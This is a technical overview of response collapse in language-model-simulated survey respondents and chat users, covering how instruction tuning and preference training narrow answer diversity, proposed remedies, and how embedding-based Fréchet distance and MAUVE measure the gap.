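# Lost diversity in LLM-simulated human responses, and its measurement with Fréchet distance (FID) and MAUVE

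## Simulated respondents and what it means for their answers to collapse

A simulated respondent is a large language model that answers a question in place of a person. Researchers use simulated respondents in surveys and experiments, and developers use them as the users of a chatbot under test. Each answer usually reads well on its own, but a model's answers to a prompt tend to concentrate on far fewer kinds of response than people give to the same prompt. This is called response collapse. It can't be detected from a single answer, so researchers compare whole sets of answers. They often use two scores, the Fréchet distance, which was adopted from the evaluation of image generators and is often still called FID, and MAUVE, which was designed for text and ranges from 0 to 1.

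### How a model answers as a person

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model is trained only to make these predictions, mostly on text that people wrote. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant, using example answers and usually preferences or rewards. The familiar chatbots and most of the models that researchers use as respondents are instruction-tuned.

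Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can give a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model assigns each candidate token a score, and the program divides all scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. A token whose score is higher than another's by g is then e^(g/T) times as likely to be drawn. When T is near 0, the program almost always picks the token with the highest score, and a larger T makes the probabilities more equal.

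To simulate a survey, a researcher writes a persona into the prompt. Lisa Argyle and colleagues named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories with demographic details and treated the combined answers as those of a virtual population. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran what is now the standard version. They drew 100 personas from the real joint distribution of race, sex, age, education, income and party, called the model once for each persona and question, and pooled the answers as if each call were an interview. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built each of 14,000 synthetic respondents from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, then compared its answers with that participant's own.

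A model simulating a chat user is given the conversation so far, with or without a persona. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) told instruction-tuned models to continue the conversation as the user and write only the next utterance. Base models don't need these instructions, so they received only the transcript, ending with the label that opens the user's turn, and the program cut off their output at the next speaker. Each model wrote eight continuations per conversation.

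### Free text or a list of options

Most simulation studies collect no free text because they ask the model to pick from a list. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 11 included any open text and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue for more, for the reasons survey methodologists have long given for asking people open questions: such questions can bring up topics the researcher never thought of, show the reasons behind an opinion, and avoid pushing respondents into categories somebody else chose. This is an argument by analogy, with no experiment to support it. The analogy's weak point is that open questions surprise researchers because people differ, whereas a model whose answers have collapsed will give the same answer each time.

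*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), however, compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers to political questions, and found that restricting the model's output to the valid options predicted people's actual choices best overall. Letting the model write freely and then classifying the text did somewhat worse on most of the surveys and took far more computation. But *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reviews studies that asked models directly for ratings and got distributions far narrower than the human ones. Its own method has the model write a free answer, then maps the text to a rating.

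Answers to a question with five options are also easier to check than free text. A researcher can count how often each option was chosen and compare two bar charts, but free text has no predefined categories to count.

### Two distributions

If a whole population answered one question, the frequency of each possible answer would give a distribution, P. A model asked the same question many times also produces a distribution of answers, Q. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE*, the paper that introduced the score, that Q depends on both the model and its sampling settings, so one model at two temperatures has two different Qs. Researchers don't observe P or Q directly. They have a human set, which is a sample of real responses from P, and a simulated set, which is a sample of model responses from Q.

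Kang and colleagues write the human distribution as a mixture over speakers. In a slightly simplified form:

P(x | c) = Σ P(z | c) · P(x | c, z), summed over z

Here x is a response, c is the context (the question, the persona and the conversation so far), and z is everything else about the speaker, such as beliefs, mood and goals. Sampling a human answer means sampling a person who fits the context, then sampling what that person would write. A persona of six attributes leaves z largely undetermined, because many people share those attributes but disagree about much else. A faithful simulator that gets the same persona twice should therefore often give two different answers.

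Instruction-tuned models often repeat the same answer when asked the same question many times. When Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o each persona and question 50 times at temperature 1, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Raising the temperature does not fully fix this. In a simpler test, they asked the model to choose between options with stated probabilities, and on some tasks the top two options' scores were 14 apart. Temperature T divides that gap, so to get odds of 70 to 30, 14/T must equal ln(70/30), or about 0.85. That requires a temperature of about 17, but the API allows a maximum of 2.

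### One question, a hundred answers

*LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025) asked five chat models, "In your own words, what does AI mean to you?" The question came from a survey of about 1,000 members of the AmeriSpeak panel, and the paper compared the models' answers with the panel's by length, readability and vocabulary. This table instead sorts the answers of 100 people and 100 model runs into kinds. All its numbers are invented.

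| Kind of answer (invented counts) | 100 people | 100 model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain definition, such as "computers that can learn" | 31 | 52 |
| A helper in daily life | 18 | 6 |
| A threat to jobs | 14 | 0 |
| "Don't know", or no interest | 12 | 0 |
| Surveillance by big companies | 9 | 0 |
| Hype, or something that doesn't work | 9 | 0 |
| A joke or a religious objection | 6 | 0 |
| Short essay with a definition, affected industries, benefits and risks | 1 | 42 |

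Each of the model's answers in the table looks fine on its own. Thirty-one people also gave a plain definition, and one person even wrote an essay. The problem is how often the model repeats the same kinds of answer. Two kinds make up 94 of its answers, while the two most common kinds among people make up 49 of the human answers.

The model never gives five kinds of answer that make up half of the human ones. This is coverage failure, in which the model does not produce responses that people give. The helper answers, 6 from the model against 18 from people, are a milder case. The essays show precision failure, in which the model produces responses that people rarely or never give. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) calls the first failure low recall and the second low precision. Pillutla and colleagues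 call them Type II and Type I errors.

Either failure can occur alone. If all 100 runs had given a plain definition, there would be no precision failure, but the answers of 69 people would have no counterpart among the model's. A simulator could also reproduce every kind of human answer and still give a tenth of its answers in a form that nobody uses. Response collapse always involves coverage failure, but whether it also involves precision failure depends on where the model's answers concentrate.

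The kinds of answer used here are a choice. Splitting "plain definition" into machines that learn and programs that imitate people would show more variety in both columns, and combining all the negative answers would show less. Any claim about how far a set of answers has collapsed depends on how a person or an algorithm sorts them.

Real answers resemble the invented ones in some respects. Huang and colleagues print one answer from an off-the-shelf model. It defines AI as machines doing work that needs human intelligence, explains how they learn from data, and ends with AI's potential to revolutionize industries. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on just 100 human responses, its answers included "hype" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself". So the model could produce such answers, but its ordinary settings kept them from appearing.

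A set of model answers can collapse even when the individual answers are richer than human ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey-takers who use chatbots, compared human and model-written answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer named four themes, compared with one in the typical human answer, but the model answers were more similar to one another.

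Judging answers one at a time therefore misses the problem. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which human judges took a GPT model for the person about 70% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50%, so the judges could tell them apart quite well but usually mistook the model for the person. The best strategy for passing such a test is to give the single most human-seeming answer every time, which is a very poor way to simulate a population because it removes the variation between people.

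### Neighbouring faults

"Model collapse" is a different problem from the collapse of simulated answers. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degenerative process across generations of models, each of which learns from data that its predecessors produced. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare material disappears first, and in the late stage the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

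The literature uses the term "model collapse" loosely. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some of them, such as shrinking variance or vanishing tails, would describe a collapsed set of survey answers well, but they all concern a feedback loop between models and data. Response collapse, which other authors call mode collapse or diversity collapse, is a property of one model's current answers, measured against people's answers, and doesn't require such a loop. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) measured both kinds of collapse in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. Before training any model on model output, they compared existing models' answers with human answers to the same prompts and found that the human answers already had more varied wording.

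A wrong average is also a separate fault from collapse. If people rate their trust in parliament at 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 (these numbers are again invented), a simulator with an average of 7 and the same standard deviation has shifted answers. Anyone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. Another simulator might match the average of 5 but have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Its answers have collapsed, and subtraction can't restore the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès analyse the two faults separately and find both in the same models.

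They also find that Gemini 2.5 Flash exaggerates the differences between personas. If the variance of the human answers is set to 1, persona explains 0.19 among real people and 0.62 among Gemini's simulated respondents. Their figures imply that Gemini's total variance was roughly 0.9, close to the human total, but that only roughly 0.27 remains among respondents with the same profile, against 0.81 for people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same exaggeration for four models on two other large surveys. A simulated sample can thus look diverse as a whole because its conservatives are all very conservative and its liberals all very liberal.

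### What the lost spread costs

How much this collapse matters depends on how a survey researcher uses the simulated answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that a pilot study needs only the direction of an effect, while a power analysis, the calculation of how many people a study must recruit, also needs the effect's size and the variance. The required sample is proportional to the variance. If simulated answers have half the true standard deviation, they have a quarter of the variance, and a researcher who trusts them will recruit a quarter of the people the study needs. Replacing respondents altogether is the most demanding use, because every property of the distribution has to be right.

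The sources disagree about using synthetic respondents for pretesting, in which a researcher tries out questions before the real survey. Suchecki and Florès, who worked with closed attitude questions, still think synthetic respondents can support it. Huang and colleagues, who worked with an open question, conclude that the mismatch hampers question design. The question format may explain some of this disagreement, because researchers pretest an open question partly to find odd readings and unexpected replies, and a collapsed set of answers leaves these out.

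Developers of assistants face a related problem because many now test and train their systems on simulated users. Mehri and colleagues warn that coverage and precision failures bias both testing and training, since an assistant that has encountered only some kinds of user may handle others badly. Kang and colleagues give an example from a travel-planning task in which the assistant opens by asking how the user is. The human user and the base model both say they are fine and thank the assistant. The instruction-tuned model says it is good and immediately asks for places that are COVID friendly and have outdoor seating, so an assistant trained on such users doesn't have to learn to ask for their preferences.

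In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users dealing with the same agent. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave their information up front, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They call the result an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used retail tasks from the same benchmark, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, so a five-point gain between two tests is hard to interpret unless the same model played the user in both.

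## Why instruction tuning concentrates responses on typical answers

A base model gives varied answers because many different people wrote the text it learned from. Further training on example answers, preferences or rewards can make its answers less varied. Much of the theory concerns rewards, but in the most detailed stage-by-stage measurements, training on example answers reduced diversity the most.

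### From many speakers to one voice

Pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to the text that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log Q(x | c), where c is a context from the training text, x is its continuation and Q is the model's distribution. This average equals a constant plus a KL divergence, which measures how badly Q stands in for P, the distribution of the training text:

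KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x | c) · log[P(x | c) / Q(x | c)], summed over x

The constant depends only on P, so training can reduce the average only by moving Q towards P. KL divergence in this direction rises sharply when Q nearly omits answers that people give. Suppose 6% of people answer a question with a joke. A model that gives jokes a probability of 0.0001, and divides the rest in the right proportions, has a divergence of 0.33. A model that instead puts 10% of its probability on answers nobody gives has a divergence of 0.11. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to cover everything people write, even if it also produces some nonsense.

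Kang and colleagues connect this to their mixture formula, given earlier, in which P(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker z in a context c. The training text has no speaker labels, but a model must still reproduce the whole mixture to match P. The argument applies to an ideal limit and assumes that the training text represents the people to be simulated. Web text doesn't represent a national population, so even a perfect base model would simulate speakers in somewhat wrong proportions.

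In assistant training, by contrast, developers want similar responses to the same prompt, in one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that the personality in z then stops depending on the context, and P(z | c) covers only things like the speaker's goals. Every draw then comes from much the same speaker. How training produces this result depends on the data and objective of each stage.

### Curated example answers

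Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. This stage uses the same loss as pretraining, so it moves the model towards the distribution of these answers. If they are all alike, the model's own answers become alike too.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) distinguishes what an answer is about from how it is written. Developers mainly want to change the writing, but ordinary fine-tuning also passes on to the model the narrow range of content in the curated answers. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the less varied the model's own stories were.

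They also compared public base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled every story by genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, probably because they fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fit the data more closely were less diverse, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced diversity further.

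The narrowness comes from the example answers, not from supervised fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. This is what we would expect from the shared loss function, and it fits the earlier case of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers became more varied after training on 100 human survey responses.

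### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that assigns each answer y a score r(y). They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability of an answer before this stage and π(y) its probability afterwards. The quantity to maximise is

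Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

−β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

If π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, the expression becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible model is therefore π\*, which weights each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

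For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers earn the same reward, tuning doesn't change their relative probabilities. If one earns more, its odds relative to the other grow exponentially with the reward gap, and faster when β is small. The distribution sharpens when reward gaps are large compared with β, especially when already common answers earn more. A modest reward advantage for rare answers would instead flatten it.

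A small majority among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer *a* and 45% prefer *b*. The usual reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the two answers start out equally likely, answer *a* gets 55% of their combined probability at the optimum when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.1 and 98% when β = 0.05. At the two lower values of β, a simulated population would lose most of the minority even though the reward model had measured its size correctly.

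GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that even perfect optimisation of the objective would often reduce diversity. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. They also point out that when two good answers earn equal rewards, lowering β leaves the rarer one just as rare relative to the other.

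*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. Every answer that was possible before training remains possible because e^(r/β) is never zero, and the paper describes this as avoiding mode collapse. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is too weak to help someone simulating a survey. An answer with a probability of 0.0001, though still possible, will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 100 responses.

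### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the rewards could favour any kind of answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they systematically favour typical ones, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. A base model's probability for a text is a convenient measure of how typical the text is, so they write the reward as

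r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out. Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into a power of π₀, because e^(α · log π₀(y)/β) equals π₀(y)^(α/β). The result is

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

Questions about opinions or feelings have many equally good answers, and among these only the power changes their relative probabilities. The next table applies two powers to five invented kinds of answer. A power of 3 means α is twice β.

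| Kind of answer | Base probability | After power 1.5 | After power 3 | Expected in 100 draws at power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain definition | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 64 |
| Helper in daily life | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Threat to jobs | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Hype | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Joke | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

At power 3, the cubes of the base probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008, 0.0005 and 0.000008, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities. The plain definition goes from 20 times as likely as the joke to 8,000 times as likely, even if no rater dislikes jokes.

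The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the answer that a base model finds more probable also gets the higher helpfulness rating. It usually does, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raises an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 42 to 47%. In a broader check across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgements, so this check doesn't measure only human preferences.

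The direction of the bias is better established than its size. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 straight into the formula gives a power of 6.7, which would leave nearly all the probability on the top answer. But the regression used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For a 100-token answer, α falls to 0.0057 and the power to about 1.06. For a five-token answer, the power is about 2.1. On this reading, the measured bias would concentrate probability considerably among short answers and hardly at all among long ones. Some of α may also reflect raters' good judgement, because the answers were matched on correctness but not on other qualities such as clarity, which may make an answer both more probable and more helpful.

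### Asking for the distribution

If reward training only sharpens the base distribution, the model may still hold information about the rarer answers. Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling tries to recover this information by changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A model that favors the most typical reply then gives a list of different jokes rather than the same joke each time. A program can then draw from the list according to the stated probabilities.

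On three creative writing tasks, verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. Much of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with one answer per request, 58.8 with a plain list and 62.5 with stated probabilities. For poems, the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9, so the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that asks for all possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 69% of the valid answers, compared with 90% for the prompt asking for all of them.

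The stated probabilities matter more when the goal is to match a distribution. When asked to name a US state, GPT-4.1 concentrates on a few states, while a full list gives every state equal weight. *Verbalized Sampling* compares the single answers, the list and the model's stated probabilities with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, which stands in for the model's undisclosed training data. The KL divergence from the web text frequencies was 0.54 for single answers, 0.44 for the list and 0.14 for the stated probabilities. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from.

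In one experiment, a model played a person while another model tried to persuade it to donate to a children's charity. The researchers compared the simulated donations with those in 200 real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a much smaller model trained on the real participants' replies, though its text was still harder to read than the participants'.

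These results are weaker evidence for typicality bias than the method's success suggests. They show that a tuned model retains much of the variety missing from its single answers. Any other cause that concentrates single answers without erasing that variety, such as narrow example answers or strict reward optimisation, would produce the same results.

### Where diversity falls during training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A third version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and measured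 the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, and it lost most of its diversity in that step. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider set of sources. It regained some of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. The same sequence of methods therefore removed diversity at different stages depending on the data. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning also retrained a model that had already lost most of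 its diversity.

Most of Olmo's loss of diversity came before DPO, the first stage that trains on preferences, which is hard to explain by raters' preferences alone. Typicality bias could still have entered earlier, because the models that wrote the example answers had already been through assistant training, and Olmo would have copied their bias. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a similar test on Tulu 3, another open model. Diversity under ordinary prompting fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO, while asking the model for a distribution of answers kept diversity at about 15%.

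Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting or sampling alone cannot restore the lost diversity. Their evidence is that Think's answers stayed just as uniform when they suppressed its written reasoning. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause, but they did not test a prompt that asks for several answers with probabilities. The Tulu result suggests that such a prompt can recover about two thirds of the base model's diversity, at least on the task tested.

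Some of the lost diversity was undesirable, because a base model can produce very diverse answers by getting arithmetic problems wrong in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers alone, using six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 83% for following formatting instructions and 57 to 64% for mathematics. It was 38% and under 10% on two programming tests, so most of the fall there came from removing wrong answers.

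Opinion questions have no wrong answers to remove in this sense, yet Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Base models produce some off-topic text even on these prompts, which inflates their diversity scores, so the drop from the base model overstates the loss of usable answers. A comparison with a set of human responses is more relevant for simulating people.

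The lost diversity was also mostly in meaning. In story writing, Think's vocabulary and phrasing became more varied after training, while its stories became more alike. Another language model judged these stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time. A developer who checked only quality and variety of wording would see improvement in both and miss the loss.

### Is the objective itself to blame?

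Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising average reward. Their analysis leaves out the language model and considers a learner that picks one outcome at a time. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Following the gradient, the log of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate

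pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1 each, and bad answers with a reward of 0 make up the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each good answer's probability by its advantage gives 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer is reinforced more even though it is no better. This widens its lead, which makes the next update even more unequal.

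Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but in their equation the drift slows as training removes bad answers, because the advantage of the good ones shrinks. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the distribution of answers would stop changing. Such training may lead to collapse in the limit, but actual runs can stop long before that. RL-Zero, which trained on rewards alone with no KL penalty, retained 93% of the base model's diversity. The loss can still be large on individual tasks. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of base diversity on school mathematics, where the reward favours one dominant solution.

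Sinha and colleagues argue that reward maximisation causes the collapse and the KL penalty opposes it, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the distribution that maximises the penalised objective is itself collapsed. Both can be right, because that distribution depends on the differences in reward between responses divided by β, the penalty's weight. A very strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and preserves its diversity, while a weak one lets small differences in reward concentrate probability on the highest-scoring responses. The penalty cannot restore diversity that supervised fine-tuning has already removed, because it ties the model to its state at the start of the reward stage.

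### Losing the ability to follow a persona

A narrow default would matter less if a persona in the prompt could reliably override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages a model's ability to override its default when given a persona. They trained models to always choose the same side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as a collectivist and an individualist one. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data.

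As training continued, the models also increasingly failed to take the other side when told to. The same happened with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the failures were worse when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed a separate question about which answer expressed the requested view. In one model, further training on that question alone raised the success rate on both tasks from near zero to over 90% and left its default view mostly unchanged.

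This is more a second kind of loss than a rival explanation of the first. A detailed persona may fail to bring back a view that training has removed. However, the experiments trained models on a deliberately one-sided signal, while commercial models learn from many objectives at once. The Gemini respondents described earlier were clearly still responding to instructions, since they differed too much by persona.

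### Different models give similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, suggests that pooling answers from several models restores less variety than the number of models would imply. According to the summary in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that answers to open-ended prompts are very similar both within a single model and between different models.

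The causes discussed so far would produce this convergence. Base models that learn from overlapping web text will often agree on the most common answer to a question. If each developer then raises those probabilities to a power, each model moves towards that answer. Fine-tuning on answers from the same few models would bring them closer still. These explanations are plausible, but the measurements of similarity don't distinguish between them. For simulation, the convergence makes agreement between two models poor evidence that people would agree.

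### Training that keeps more variety

Springer and colleagues try to protect the range of content that a model learned in pretraining. They add short tags to the pretraining text, such as its topic and location, so that the model learns to produce tags before text. During fine-tuning, the model learns how to write an answer from given tags, but not which tags to choose. With a model of 2.5 billion parameters, story diversity was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 after fine-tuning with the tags, which closes about 85% of the gap. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same. The tags have to be used from pretraining onwards, since adding them only during fine-tuning helped much less.

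Most other methods change the rewards. Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by how often the answer occurs, which makes its ideal probability proportional to its original reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add reward to good answers that have low probability under the starting model, so that all good answers have equal probability in the target distribution. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several more methods, including DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting preference data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise.

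*Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to answer under several numbered roles, and rewards each answer for differing from the most similar other answer. Only answers above a quality threshold receive this reward, so the model isn't rewarded for irrelevant or garbled text. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before this training. On a set of open-ended prompts, its diversity score was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO.

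Changing the KL penalty is another option. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences that might prevent the loss of diversity. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence may not be enough, since *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that both directions tend to produce concentrated target distributions when penalties are weak and rewards are equal.

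Several of these methods aim at a distribution that no human population has. Giving every good answer equal probability is useful for brainstorming, but a simulator that gives jokes and plain definitions equally often would still misrepresent how people answer. A method from Dierking and colleagues is better suited to simulation. It lets a developer specify how often each perspective should appear, and penalises the model when its answers, pooled across relevant prompts, depart from those proportions. At the optimum, the penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative probabilities of answers within it. In a preliminary test, the method moved a model's answers closer to the chosen proportions while the model still learned to earn reward on a different value. However, the developer has to supply the proportions, and for a new survey question those are what the researcher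 hoped to learn from the simulation.

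## Turning responses into embeddings: what is kept and what is lost

To compare free-text answers, the Fréchet distance and MAUVE both rely on a model called an encoder to convert each answer into an embedding, a list (or vector) of often a thousand or more numbers. Both scores use only these embeddings, so they can't detect any difference between human and model answers that the encoder doesn't capture.

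### An encoder can hide differences but not create them

Let φ be the encoder. It turns P, the distribution of human texts, into a distribution of vectors φ(P), and does the same with the model's distribution Q. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, give the consequence for a large family of divergences D that includes KL divergence:

D(φ(P) ‖ φ(Q)) ≤ D(P ‖ Q)

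The two sides are equal if no two texts share a vector. When texts do share one, two different distributions of texts can produce the same distribution of vectors.

An embedding that ignores word order can lose the difference between opposing answers. With GloVe, an older encoder, each word has one fixed vector, and a text's embedding is the average of its words' vectors. Suppose half the people in a survey write "I trust judges, not police" and the other half write "I trust police, not judges", while a model always writes the first. Both answers contain the same words, so they have the same embedding, and the simulated set is indistinguishable from the human set even though the model never gives the second answer.

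The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures this loss. It is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from an equal mixture of the two, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that do not overlap. In this example it is 0.22 for the texts and 0 for the embeddings. Modern encoders rarely give two different texts exactly the same vector, but the vectors can be so close that the difference between the texts barely affects a score.

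The inequality makes large gaps more informative than small ones. Apart from sampling error, a gap between two sets of embeddings must come from a real difference between the texts, but a small gap may only mean that the encoder discarded the difference. The inequality doesn't cover the Fréchet distance, which compares vectors rather than probabilities of texts. But that distance is also zero when the two sets of vectors are identical, so it can't detect differences that the encoder discards either.

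### Choices before the comparison

An encoder can read a response alone or together with its question. "Yes, every day" is hard to interpret without the question, but including the question can drown out the answer. Suppose a left-to-right encoder reads a question of m tokens followed by an answer of n tokens, and the researcher averages all the token vectors. The question's vectors are the same whatever the answer, because the encoder computes them before it reaches the answer. If two answers of equal length have average vectors a and b, the embeddings of the full texts differ by

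[n / (m + n)] · (a − b)

Averaging token vectors over both a 40-token question and its 10-token answer shrinks the difference between answers to a fifth. In a pooled comparison over many questions, most of the spread among the embeddings would come from the questions, which are the same in both sets. Averaging over only the answer's tokens avoids this, and the question still influences their vectors.

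Language models compute a vector for every token, so the researcher also has to decide how to get one vector for the whole text. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, mainly use the last token's vector from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because in a left-to-right model only that vector can reflect the entire text. For BERT, which reads in both directions, they use a special token that stands for the whole input, and they also repeat their analyses with averages over all tokens. Researchers can also use a model built to embed whole texts, which developers usually train to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. Mehri and colleagues use Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and Kang and colleagues use Google's gemini-embedding-2.

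Many researchers then process the vectors further. Mehri and colleagues normalise them, dividing each vector by its length so that all have length 1. For two normalised vectors u and v with an angle θ between them,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so only their directions matter, and any information in their original lengths is lost.

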